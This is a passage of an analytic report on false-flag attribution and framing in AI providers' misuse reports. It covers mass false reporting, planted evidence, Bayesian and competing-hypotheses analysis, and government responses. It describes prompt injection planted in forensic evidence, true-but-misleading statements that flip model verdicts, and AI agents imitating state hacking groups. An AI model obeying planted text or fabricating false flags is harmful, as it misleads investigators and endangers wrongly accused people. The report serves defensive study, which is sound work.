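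Twitter suspended the accounts, but that did not reveal who had set them up. The story came out because Dickerson presented a shortened version of the report at a private meeting in Washington in September 2018, where all 13 attendees had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Shane, who had been invited to speak about Russian disinformation, heard about the project there and later got people to discuss it on the record. Facebook closed five accounts after the article appeared. If the internal report is accurate, Moore's campaign had been roughly right about which side was responsible, but in 2017 it had no evidence and few people believed it.

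### False complaints about real people

States and their supporters have more often tried to get platforms to punish a critic than to blame a country. The usual method is mass reporting, in which many accounts complain about the same person in the hope that the company will remove that person's account.

The best evidence comes from Meta, because it receives the complaints through its own systems. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints about activists and other critics of the government. The following April, Meta removed about 200 accounts operated from Russia that had repeatedly filed false reports about people in Ukraine and Russia, according to CNN (2022). A few months later, Meta (2022) reported removing another such network in Indonesia. Meta named the countries these networks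 operated from, but when it announced the Vietnamese and Russian removals, it did not say that a government ran either network.

The Weekend Leader's *Meta purges mass reporting network in Russia for violating its policies* reports that the network accused its targets of hate speech, bullying and "inauthenticity", meaning that they were not who they claimed to be. Most of the false complaints in these cases concern what a person wrote. The accusation of inauthenticity brings the Russian case closer to framing because it concerns identity, which an attribution team also has to judge.

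The most detailed description of the method comes from the ChatGPT user who reported on the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user called this work "cyber special operations" and referred to more than 100 tactics for pressuring and silencing critics. In one set of prompts, the user explained how to trigger automated enforcement so that the platforms would take down dissidents' accounts.

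One target was Hui Bo, a dissident who posts on X. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to Hui's tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports that his answers broke the rules. A moderator who looked at the reported posts would have seen that Hui really had written them, but the reports left out how he had been provoked.

OpenAI checked these claims against what anyone could see online, and separated them from what it could confirm.

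| What the user claimed | What OpenAI could establish |
|---|---|
| Operators provoked Hui and filed thousands of reports | Could not confirm that anyone sent them |
| X restricted Hui's account as a result | The account was restricted on 29 November 2025, but the cause is unknown |
| Dozens of lookalike accounts hid the real one | X searches showed other accounts with Hui's name and picture |
| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts resembling Hui's, all created on 5 December 2024 |
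| Operators backed some false reports with AI-generated "screenshots" | No matching activity visible from outside |
| Operators forged documents from a US county court to get a platform to remove content | No confirmation; the user quoted an official saying the attempt was never completed |

The restriction and the lookalike accounts make the claim about the reports believable. But X might restrict an account that constantly argues with trolls even without those reports, and an operator writing to superiors would be tempted to take the credit. The Alabama report has the same weakness, since its author also wanted to impress its readers. X could settle the question by checking who complained about Hui and when.

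The cases in the last two rows would be the closest precedents for deceiving a provider, because they involve invented evidence presented directly to a company, but they are also the least certain. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, described such tactics as "the weaponization of platform governance" in the company's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*.

The size of the programme is uncertain too. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* pointed out that OpenAI had evidence of only one account. The user wrote of 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI found posts that matched some of the activity, but nobody outside can count the staff. The systems the operators wanted to exploit also worked against them. The user wrote that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts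 within days of the start of the campaign against the prime minister. Hui's account was restricted but still active at the end of November 2025, as was the account of a pro-Taiwan user whom the operation said it had attacked with false reports and more than 50 fake accounts.

Anthropic found a similar plan in GTG-14010, the operation that tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The actor planned coordinated mass reporting of journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, notably those at the Uyghur Post. Bot accounts would spread hostile material, and another part of the plan, "foreign front delegitimization", apparently meant portraying the journalists as agents of a foreign power. This accusation about sponsorship would be aimed at readers, not at Anthropic. Anthropic describes only the planning, so it is unknown whether anyone filed a complaint. An Iranian security unit also used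 Claude to build a bot for mass reporting on Telegram.

In these Chinese and Iranian cases, the operators used AI models to deceive other companies. They wanted X or Telegram to punish someone and would have preferred that OpenAI and Anthropic notice nothing.

### Planted files that led to arrests

The main precedent for planted digital evidence with serious consequences is an Indian terrorism case. On 1 January 2018, critics and supporters of the government clashed near Bhima Koregaon, a village in Maharashtra. Police linked the violence to a banned Maoist party, raided activists' homes and arrested several people. They found files on the defendants' computers, including a letter about a plot to assassinate Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The authorities eventually jailed 16 people.

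Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics company, examined copies of the disks. It found that the letter had reached one computer through NetWire, a commercially available program that lets an intruder control a machine remotely. The letter was one of many files delivered this way.

SentinelLabs' *ModifiedElephant APT and a Decade of Fabricating Evidence* connected the intrusion to a hacking group active since at least 2012. SentinelLabs, the research arm of an American security company, named the group ModifiedElephant. The group emailed its targets infected attachments, tailored to subjects such as activism or climate change, and sometimes tried the same person several times in a day. After gaining access, it mostly monitored its targets, but in some cases it later planted incriminating files shortly before police made arrests.

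The timing is the strongest evidence that the defendants did not save the files themselves. The intruder created and organised nearly identical evidence on several unrelated victims' computers within about 15 minutes. It is hard to see how the owners could have done that by coincidence. The hacking tools were too common to identify anyone.

Who ran ModifiedElephant is still disputed. SentinelLabs wrote that its activity "aligns sharply with Indian state interests" and that its attacks correlated with arrests in politically charged cases, but it did not name an agency. The Record went a little further by calling the group "state-linked" in its headline, *Jailed Indian activist was targeted by state-linked hacking group, report says*. In *Did hacker for hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon 16*, the anthropologist Shah (2024) asks whether the group was the Pune police, a cell elsewhere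 in the government or part of the National Investigation Agency, which took over the case, and argues that mercenary hackers probably planted the files. The Chinese security company Antiy also says that the group framed its Indian targets, but its report adds only a little evidence because it draws partly on other researchers' work and accuses the same group of spying on China.

Indian authorities have not accepted that the evidence was planted. The National Investigation Agency said in 2021 that a police laboratory had found no malware on the laptop of one defendant, Rona Wilson, and it has continued the prosecution. *Elgar Parishad Case* (Joshi) reports that the agency asked a court to cancel the bail of two defendants for attending a meeting with others accused in the case, after making similar requests about two more. On 29 August 2026 the court refused to cancel bail for the four defendants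 but cautioned them, according to *Bhima Koregaon Case* (Benwal, 2026). The case was still open more than four years after SentinelLabs published its findings.

In 2021, SentinelLabs described a similar case outside India, in which a group connected with Turkey planted incriminating files on journalists' computers so that the national police could justify arresting them.

The Indian case is a good precedent for planted evidence leading to punishment, but a less certain one for deceiving investigators. If the hackers worked for the police, as Shah considers possible, they were trying to deceive the courts and the public, not the police. A state that framed a rival on an AI platform would have to deceive a company it did not control.

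### Comparing the cases

| Case | Target | Who was deceived | Result | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Birmingham | A Senate candidate, with Russia as the supposed helper | Some journalists and their readers | National press coverage; probably no effect on the election | Insiders talked |
| Hui Bo | A Chinese dissident | X, if the user's claims are true | A restricted account, cause unconfirmed | The operator had ChatGPT edit the reports |
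| GTG-14010 | Uyghur journalists | Nobody, as far as is known | A plan | Anthropic investigated the account |
| Network in Vietnam | Critics of the government | Facebook's complaint system was the intended victim | Hundreds or thousands of false complaints | Meta investigated |
| Bhima Koregaon | Activists, lawyers and academics | Courts, and perhaps the police | 16 people jailed; case still open | Outside experts examined the disks |

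Meta's case is the only one in the table in which the company under attack is known to have found the deception itself. Meta had an advantage because thousands of complaints from linked accounts form a pattern that the company can look for. A state framing a rival on an AI platform might need only one convincing account. Platforms' rules against abusive reporting, which a later section discusses, are designed for large numbers of complainants.

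Independent experts could copy the disks that held the evidence against the Indian defendants and search them for signs of an intruder. A country accused in a misuse report would lack that advantage.

These cases also show that it is easier to get someone punished than to get a state blamed. A moderator handling a complaint, like a provider banning an account, only has to decide whether someone broke the rules, and most of the false complaints exploited this kind of decision. Blaming a state requires working out who sponsored the activity, and only Project Birmingham clearly tried to mislead people about that. It used crude evidence aimed at voters and reporters, and some of the reporters doubted it immediately.

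The targets were also much weaker than a state. A dissident can appeal to X, and a jailed activist can hire a forensic expert, but neither has an intelligence service that could find out who planted the evidence. A framed government often would have one, though like Moore's campaign, it might have trouble persuading anyone.

There is good precedent for pro-government groups abusing a platform's complaint system, and for planted files putting innocent people at risk of long prison sentences. The precedent for faking a foreign state's involvement on social media is weaker, because it rests on the organisers' own boasts. The malware cases in the previous section are better evidence that a government will plant clues pointing to another country. There is no known case in which a state planted evidence on an AI platform, the provider named the wrong country, and a government then acted on the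 report.

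## How can an analyst tell planted evidence from real evidence?

An analyst usually can't tell planted evidence from real evidence by examining one clue, because a well-made forgery looks real. The analyst can learn more by estimating how likely the clue would be if the suspected state were guilty and how likely it would be if someone were framing that state, then using Bayes' rule to turn the two estimates into a judgement.

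The rule starts with a prior, the probability an analyst gives an explanation before seeing the clue. The analyst multiplies each prior by the probability of finding the clue if that explanation were true, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent:

P(explanation given clue) = P(explanation) × P(clue if explanation is true) ÷ total of these products for all explanations

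### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider suspects that a rival of its home country is behind an account. Before looking at the details, an analyst estimates a 70 percent chance that the rival is responsible, a 2 percent chance that another state is framing the rival, and a 28 percent chance that the user is an unrelated actor.

The analyst then finds a clue that anyone could forge, such as the user's claim to work for one of the rival's ministries. The rival's real operators would leave such a clue 30 percent of the time, since most of them don't discuss their employer. A framer would leave it 90 percent of the time, because the framer wants the provider to find it. An unrelated actor would leave it 3 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates by the probabilities the analyst held before finding the clue gives 0.21, 0.018 and 0.0084. Dividing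 each product by their total gives the second row of the table.

| Evidence so far | Rival | Framing | Unrelated actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2% | 28% |
| One easily forged clue | 89% | 8% | 4% |
| Two easily forged clues | 79% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Two easily forged clues and one that is hard to forge | 99% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The first clue strengthens the case against the rival because it almost rules out an unrelated actor. A second independent clue of the same kind weakens the case, because the unrelated actor is already almost ruled out and the clue is three times as likely if the rival is being framed as if it is guilty. With a fourth such clue, framing would become the most likely explanation, at 70 percent.

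A clue that is hard to forge instead raises the probability that the rival is guilty. Suppose the analyst would find such a clue 40 percent of the time if the rival were guilty, 2 percent of the time if someone were framing the rival, and 1 percent of the time otherwise. If the probability of guilt stood at 79 percent after two easily forged clues, finding this one would bring it back to about 99 percent. Searching for it and failing would lower the probability to 70 percent.

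An analyst who never considered framing would get a very different answer from the same clues. With only the rival and the unrelated actor as suspects, two easily faked clues would raise the probability that the rival was responsible to 99.6 percent, and each further one would raise it more.

The result depends on the prior probability of framing, which nobody knows. If it were 0.2 percent instead of 2, the probability that the rival is guilty would still be 97 percent after two easily faked clues. If it were 10 percent, framing would be slightly more likely than the rival's guilt after the same two clues. A low prior seems reasonable because there is no known case of framing on an AI platform, but a prior of zero is hard to defend given the history of cyberattacks.

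### Counting one disguise once

The example assumes that the two easily faked clues are independent, but real clues often aren't. A single decision to pose as a ministry official will lead someone to write in the ministry's language, keep its office hours and complain about its managers. A genuine official would also do all three.

If the second clue nearly always accompanies the first, whoever is behind the account, it adds almost no information, and the probabilities should stay close to 89, 8 and 4 percent. An analyst who treats the two clues as independent will overestimate the chance that the rival is guilty if they haven't considered framing, and underestimate it if they have.

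Before adding up clues, an analyst should group those that one person could have produced with one lie. Sources that relied on the same tip should also be grouped, as should providers that recorded abuse through the same stolen key.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Few analysts have probabilities like these. Many learn a simpler method, analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA and described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) treats the book as the standard training text for intelligence analysts and notes that the method includes asking whether someone planted the evidence.

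The analyst draws up a table of the possible explanations and the evidence, then looks mainly for conflicts between them, because evidence that fits the favoured explanation often fits the others too. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) explains that this is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a favoured explanation.

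In a fictional case, an account drafted deceptive emails to a port authority for two months. The analyst first lists the possible explanations, ideally with colleagues who disagree. The account could belong to the government of a country called B, another state framing B, or criminals. Framing should have its own column in the analyst's table, separate from hiding one's identity, because only a framer needs the clues to point to one culprit. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021) makes a similar distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks.

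Next, the analyst lists the evidence and marks each item as consistent with an explanation, inconsistent with it or not applicable. The benchmark *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well language models come up with hypotheses, uses the same three marks.

| Evidence | B's government | Another state framing B | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in B's language, during B's office hours | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
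| User twice mentions working for B's transport ministry | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Nobody tried to sell the stolen emails or demand a ransom | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| A ministry form uses a letterhead withdrawn three years ago | Inconsistent | Consistent | Not applicable |
| User summarised the ministry's budget six weeks before its publication | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

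The analyst then removes any evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations. That includes the first row, since criminals in B would also write in B's language and work during B's daytime. The criminal explanation has three inconsistencies with the remaining evidence and looks unlikely. The explanations involving B's government and the framer have one each.

A tie in the count doesn't make the two explanations equally likely. Offices often use old stationery, so the letterhead is weak evidence against B's government. The budget is stronger evidence against framing, because a framer would have had to obtain an unpublished document from inside the ministry. The leading explanation is therefore that B's government was responsible.

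Heuer's next step is to ask how much the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, and what would follow if they were wrong. In this case almost everything depends on the budget, so it is worth taking an afternoon to check whether it was already public. If a local newspaper had printed a leaked copy two months earlier, anyone could have summarised it, and the analyst would have little evidence left to distinguish B from someone framing B.

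The analyst should then describe all the explanations, not just the most likely one, and say what future evidence would change their ranking. Months of routine ministry paperwork on the same account would favour explanation B. A second account on the same equipment, whose user claimed to work for another country's ministry, would favour deception.

*Before the Action* also describes two techniques that would help here. In an assumptions check, the analyst identifies unstated assumptions, such as that one person wrote all the prompts. In a what-if analysis, the analyst assumes an unlikely explanation is true and works backwards to how it could have happened. An analyst who assumed that a foreign state was framing its rival would ask how that state got the budget.

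The Bayesian example shows a weakness in the table. The table marks the remarks about the ministry as "consistent" with both B's government and the framer, although a framer would be much more likely to make them. An analyst who only counts inconsistencies ignores that difference in likelihood, which is the main reason to distrust clues that are easy to fake.

According to *Analytic Abduction* (2026), the method also leaves the analyst to judge, unaided, how the explanations interact and how much evidence is enough to commit to one. Interaction matters because two explanations can both be true. When the Russian group Turla worked through Iranian hackers' servers, both Iran and Russia had broken into the victims' networks. If a table had made the analyst choose one explanation, either choice would have been wrong.

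### Deception checklists and incongruities

Intelligence analysts also use checklists to decide when to seriously consider the possibility of deception. Heuer and Randolph Pherson's *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010) gives four, each with an acronym.

MOM stands for motive, opportunity and means. For the fictional account, the analyst would ask who gains if B is blamed, whether that party could expect the provider to notice the account, and whether it has people who can write in B's bureaucratic language for two months. Motive is the weakest of the three tests because most countries have an enemy that would benefit from seeing them accused.

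POP stands for past opposition practices, meaning what the suspected deceiver has done before. Russia planted clues pointing to North Korea in the Olympic Destroyer malware, so an analyst would take the possibility of Russian framing more seriously than framing by a country with no such record. But a country with no record may have framed others without being caught.

The third checklist, MOSES, covers how easily sources can be manipulated, and it is probably the most useful for an AI provider. Users control everything they type or upload, while the provider controls its own logs, though a relay or a stolen key can make accurate logs misleading. Only the ministry should control the contents of an unpublished budget. Sorting the evidence by who controls it quickly shows how much of a case would remain if the user had lied throughout.

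In EVE, the evaluation of evidence, an analyst checks whether each item is accurate, whether independent sources agree, whether expected evidence is missing, and how easily someone could have fabricated the item. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers disguised one programmer's code as another's. Most successful imitations required changes to ten lines or fewer, so a match in coding style should carry little weight by itself.

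In *Detecting Deception* (2002), Barton Whaley and Jeffrey Busby took a more general approach and looked for incongruities, details that don't fit together. They argued that a deceiver has to hide something real and show something false, and that an imperfection in either can give the deception away. For example, the forged header in Olympic Destroyer indicated older programming tools than the ones that had built the file.

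Genuine operations contain oddities too. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic exposed in September 2026 had a few targets that didn't fit Russian interests well, and people misremember dates and reuse old forms. An oddity is evidence of deception only if a deceiver would be more likely to produce it than an honest user or an ordinary criminal. The analyst therefore needs some idea of how often oddities appear in normal accounts.

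Even experienced people often miss the inconsistencies that reveal deception. In *Detecting Deception* (2001), Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues asked 24 audit partners at international accounting firms to review four cases based on real companies. The auditors didn't know that each company had committed financial fraud. Many missed the manipulations, but a few consistently caught them. This suggests that detecting deception is a skill that even senior professionals may lack.

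### Do the methods work?

Agencies have taught competing-hypotheses analysis for decades, but the few controlled tests of it are discouraging. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 intelligence analysts to judge how likely a person was to belong to each of four fictional tribes, a problem with a correct statistical answer. One group used the method, which they had just learned, while the other used no particular method.

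The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate and came closer to obeying the rules of probability. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's answers so that they added up properly, and combined the answers of several analysts. This reduced the average error by 61 percent, a far larger gain than anyone has shown for the tables.

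Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined analysts' written work in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. The trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it could make judgements less consistent and less accurate. The two papers have authors in common, the same sample size and similar tasks, so they are better counted as one test.

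Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Whitesmith (2019), in *The efficacy of ACH in mitigating serial position effects and confirmation bias*, found no statistically significant benefit.

Heuer claimed only that an orderly process improves the odds of a correct answer and leaves a record that others can check. Critics can fairly dispute the first claim, because the process didn't improve the odds in these tests. The record is still useful to a provider, because a colleague who thinks someone forged the budget can see at once how that would affect the conclusion.

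Defenders of the method can also object that the tribe problem was nothing like an investigation, because it gave the analysts a complete list of explanations and honest information. In real cases, analysts may leave an explanation off the list, and in the Bayesian example that mistake changed the answer from 79 to 99.6 percent. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the method works against planted evidence. It is probably best to use the tables to make sure someone has considered framing, and to get the probabilities from several people working separately.

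### Contests with a known attacker

Attribution is hard to automate because nobody knows for certain who carried out most real attacks. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by using records from a hacking contest at the 2013 DEFCON security conference. Twenty teams attacked one another's computers while defending their own, and the organisers recorded who sent what to whom.

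The records contained about 10 million attacks. For each target, the researchers trained several programs on the first 90 percent of the attacks and tested them on the rest. The programs used patterns of bytes and processor instructions in the attacking code to identify the team behind each attack. The best one was right 37 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for guessing.

Most of the errors involved what the researchers called deception, in which several teams sent the same attack code to the same target, usually because one team had captured another's code and reused it. Deceptive attacks made up just under 35 percent of the distinct attacks but almost 90 percent of the total when repeats were counted.

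The researchers then removed some of the copies from the training data. Accuracy rose to 42 percent when they kept each piece of code only for the three teams that had used it most often, but fell to 34 percent when they kept it only for the team that had used it first. The copies therefore contained useful information about who tended to copy.

A team that reuses a rival's code to score points isn't necessarily trying to get the rival blamed. The study therefore shows how much ordinary reuse interferes with a program's attributions, and deliberate imitation should interfere at least as much.

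Another approach uses software that compares conflicting arguments about who carried out an attack. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) starts from the observation that attackers can easily plant false clues. Its framework has two models. One holds background facts with probabilities, such as a 50 to 90 percent chance that a program both contains a hint of one country's involvement and was built on an English-language computer. The other holds arguments about who did it, which may contradict one another. An argument survives if no other argument defeats it, and the analyst can see why.

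*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to the contest data. Some of its rules always held, while others held only until contrary evidence appeared. For example, a team that had already used a piece of code might be a suspect, unless it usually took much longer to copy an attack. The rules cut the list of suspects from 19 to about six on average, and a program then chose among the remaining teams. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent.

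The best version reached 62 percent accuracy, partly by lengthening the suspect list again with teams that tended to copy at similar speeds. The longer list included the true attacker in 78 percent of cases. In the other 22 percent, the program could not identify the attacker because the rules had already removed the guilty team. Real investigators have a harder task because they don't start with a complete list of suspects.

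In *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks*, Karafili, Wang and Lupu (2019) added political and social evidence. One of their rules treats a group that claims responsibility for an attack as a suspect. A second rule, which takes priority, clears anyone who lacks the ability to carry out the attack. These rules would have given investigators a reason to doubt the jihadist claim in the TV5Monde case. Their program can also suggest what evidence to look for next.

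The researchers took the rules by hand from public reports on past attacks and did not evaluate whether they were correct. AI has made at least one of them less reliable. The rule is that an attack needs a lot of resources if it uses a previously unknown software flaw, and the Changsha group with its two undergraduates showed that this inference is now weaker. An attribution program built from old cases can keep applying outdated assumptions.

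More data doesn't necessarily help. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) simulated 96 campaigns by eight invented state hacking groups and tested whether combining clues from several campaigns made the culprit easier to identify. The combined method was right 31 percent of the time, while a simpler method that compared each new campaign with an average profile of each group was right 43 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the difference could be due to chance and the data were synthetic. Still, Weinberg plausibly attributes the result to the groups being so similar that more clues of the same kind could not distinguish them.

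### Language models as analysts

*A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) gives the usual argument for automating attribution, that human analysts are slow and subjective. Language models are fast and can read whole reports, not just byte patterns, but they may also be easy to mislead.

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on a range of analysts' tasks, including detecting false flags. They scored this task with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed false flags and false alarms. GPT-5 scored 0.68, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.50 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.49. A model specialised in cybersecurity scored lowest, at 0.29.

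GPT-5 did much better at linking attacks to known groups, with 89 percent accuracy. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern is worrying because someone trying to frame a rival would benefit from an analyst who is good at recognising known groups but poor at noticing imitations. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

Meng and colleagues also changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the date of a report or the victim's industry, and checked whether the culprit in the model's answer changed. Using the answers that stayed the same raised the false flag scores by 0.07 to 0.12. They recommend recording how many campaigns have used an address or file before treating it as a sign of any one group.

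The check would be less useful against a careful framer, who would copy another attacker's techniques. It treats tools and techniques as the proper basis for attribution and varies only the surrounding details, such as the date on the report. A model could therefore name the same innocent country every time.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five well-known Russian, Chinese and North Korean hacking groups on simulated networks. When the agents got far enough into a network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques they used appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. The paper concludes that false flags have become "trivially accessible" to anyone with a suitable model.

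That conclusion goes too far, because no analysts took part and so the study doesn't show that anyone would have been fooled. The paper describes the results both as good enough to be mistaken for the real groups and as bearing "little resemblance to their assigned profiles". The early stages of the attacks looked the same whichever group an agent was imitating, and the agents left out custom malware and attempts to cover their tracks. Many hacking groups also share techniques, so an agent can match a group's list of techniques fairly well without closely resembling the group. Most of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security products. The study does show that a match with a published list of techniques is now easy to fake.

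Unlike a human analyst, an AI analyst can also treat text in the evidence as an instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted on a seized device could change the conclusion of an AI-assisted investigation. The attackers it considers include a third party who wants to frame someone. Providers face a similar problem, because OpenAI's investigators use its models to follow leads through users' chats, and the users wrote much of that text.

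Existing defences mostly look for hidden commands, and a plain false statement contains none. But such statements don't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a study by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that a piece of code had already been audited made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight models.

Planted evidence can even be true. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added accurate but misleading statements to medical and cybersecurity problems. In one case, a correct remark about how a program handled memory did not address a separate security concern. Additions that passed a source check and went undetected by a second check overturned about half of the verdicts that one model had originally got right. The tests didn't involve attribution, but a user could similarly plant real facts about a ministry, and an assistant that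 checked each fact would find no error.

Some AI systems give more than one answer. *AURA* (2025), which uses several language models to link attacks to groups and countries, gives its two most likely answers because deception and shared methods leave the result uncertain. Two names reflect that uncertainty better than one, but a government deciding whom to punish will probably still want a single answer.

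Another kind of automated check identifies the attacking software. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that detect which AI model is carrying out an attack, and which program is controlling it, even when the model has instructions to give a false name. The traps can't reveal who is running the software, since anyone can use a popular model, but they could expose a planted link between a user and an attack. If a user boasted to Claude about an attack and the traps showed that a different model had carried it out, investigators would have reason to doubt that the user was behind it.

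### Deceivers who know the checks

Most of these methods are public, so a capable deceiver can prepare for them. Game theorists study this as a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and chooses what message to send. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) explains that in equilibrium each side adapts its strategy to the other's. For example, if analysts stop trusting remarks about employers, framers will stop relying on them.

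A guilty state that knows analysts look for incongruities could also leave a clumsy clue in its own operation, hoping they will decide that someone framed it. An incongruity is therefore better evidence that something is wrong with one item than that the suspect is innocent.

A deceiver can prepare for some checks better than others. Remarks in a chat are easy to plant, but obtaining an unpublished budget requires a spy, and a provider may compare the account with records the deceiver has never seen. Checks that depend on secret or independently held information should lose less value when the method becomes public, but outsiders can't repeat them.

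Analysts can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a framer could have produced any evidence, then nothing can count against framing, and every state that misused a chatbot could always use framing as an excuse. In the Bayesian example, they would give the hard clue the same 40 percent probability under framing as under the rival's guilt. The probability that the rival is guilty would then stay at about 80 percent instead of rising to 99, and no later discovery could raise it.

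The framing explanation should be as specific as the accusation. Anyone who proposes it should be able to say who could have planted the evidence, how they would have obtained the parts that are hard to get, and what traces planting it would have left. If a proper search finds none of those traces, the probability of framing should fall, just as the probability that the rival was responsible fell when the hard clue was not found.

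## Do AI companies' misuse reports change government policy?

A misuse report that names the wrong country does the most harm if a government acts on it. American officials act on these reports mostly by calling hearings, writing memos and sending diplomatic warnings. The reports have had much less visible effect on penalties.

It is often hard to tell whether a report changed officials' minds or just gave them something to cite. Comparing dates sometimes settles the question, because a report can't have caused a decision that officials had already made.

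### Congress and the espionage report

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, a hacking campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Thirteen days later, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee and two subcommittee chairmen asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing in December. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025) cites only two sources, Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article published the same day. According to CyberScoop, the committee commended Anthropic for disclosing the campaign.

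The report clearly caused this letter, but the committee might have held a similar hearing even without the report, though with different witnesses. The committee wrote that it was already examining AI, quantum computing and cloud services, and it wanted to discuss them together.

The committee treated China's responsibility as established and didn't ask how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. It repeated some of Anthropic's caveats, for example that Claude had exaggerated its progress and invented credentials, but these concern how well the attack worked, not who was behind it.

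Still, most of the committee's questions didn't depend on whether China was responsible. Its main worry was that AI agents had carried out most of an intrusion and that attackers could use the same methods against cloud companies. Both concerns would apply equally if the attackers had been criminals or had worked for another state. If Anthropic had named the wrong country, the committee would have been embarrassed, but the hearing would still have been useful. Sanctions against an innocent country would serve no purpose, but the letter didn't propose any.

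### The distillation allegations

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation, training one model on another's answers, is not illegal and that developers do it in many countries. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, and both accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this covertly on a huge scale.

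The main allegations came in February 2026. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic said that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek.

The American government responded in April. A member of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing,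 according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Anthropic had named the same three companies two months earlier. The match suggests that the State Department relied on Anthropic's disclosure, although officials could have had their own intelligence about the companies. In the memo, Kratsios wrote that the government had information about the campaigns. But even the Just Security article, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies that said they were victims.

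The bill would give the government a formal way to penalise companies over such allegations. Within 180 days, the executive branch would have to identify the foreign entities that had attacked American models and the networks that had supplied those entities with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which prevents American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. The president could also freeze the attackers' property.

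A separate government assessment would protect a wrongly accused company if officials brought their own evidence, but much less if they mainly reviewed what the accuser had sent them. The bill requires officials to consult the targeted American firms and sets up a confidential channel for their information, so either is possible.

### Why the penalties lagged

By July, the administration was openly threatening penalties. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft. That month, American officials also raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Reuters reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*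 (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the United States still had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation.

DeepSeek's case shows that a provider's allegation may matter little to such a decision. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, before Anthropic accused it of anything, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. A State Department official had said that DeepSeek supported China's military and had tried to get restricted American chips through shell companies. But the Commerce Department hadn't published the listing as of June 2026, even after Anthropic's report. The listings of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies were on hold because the administration didn't want to escalate tensions with Beijing.

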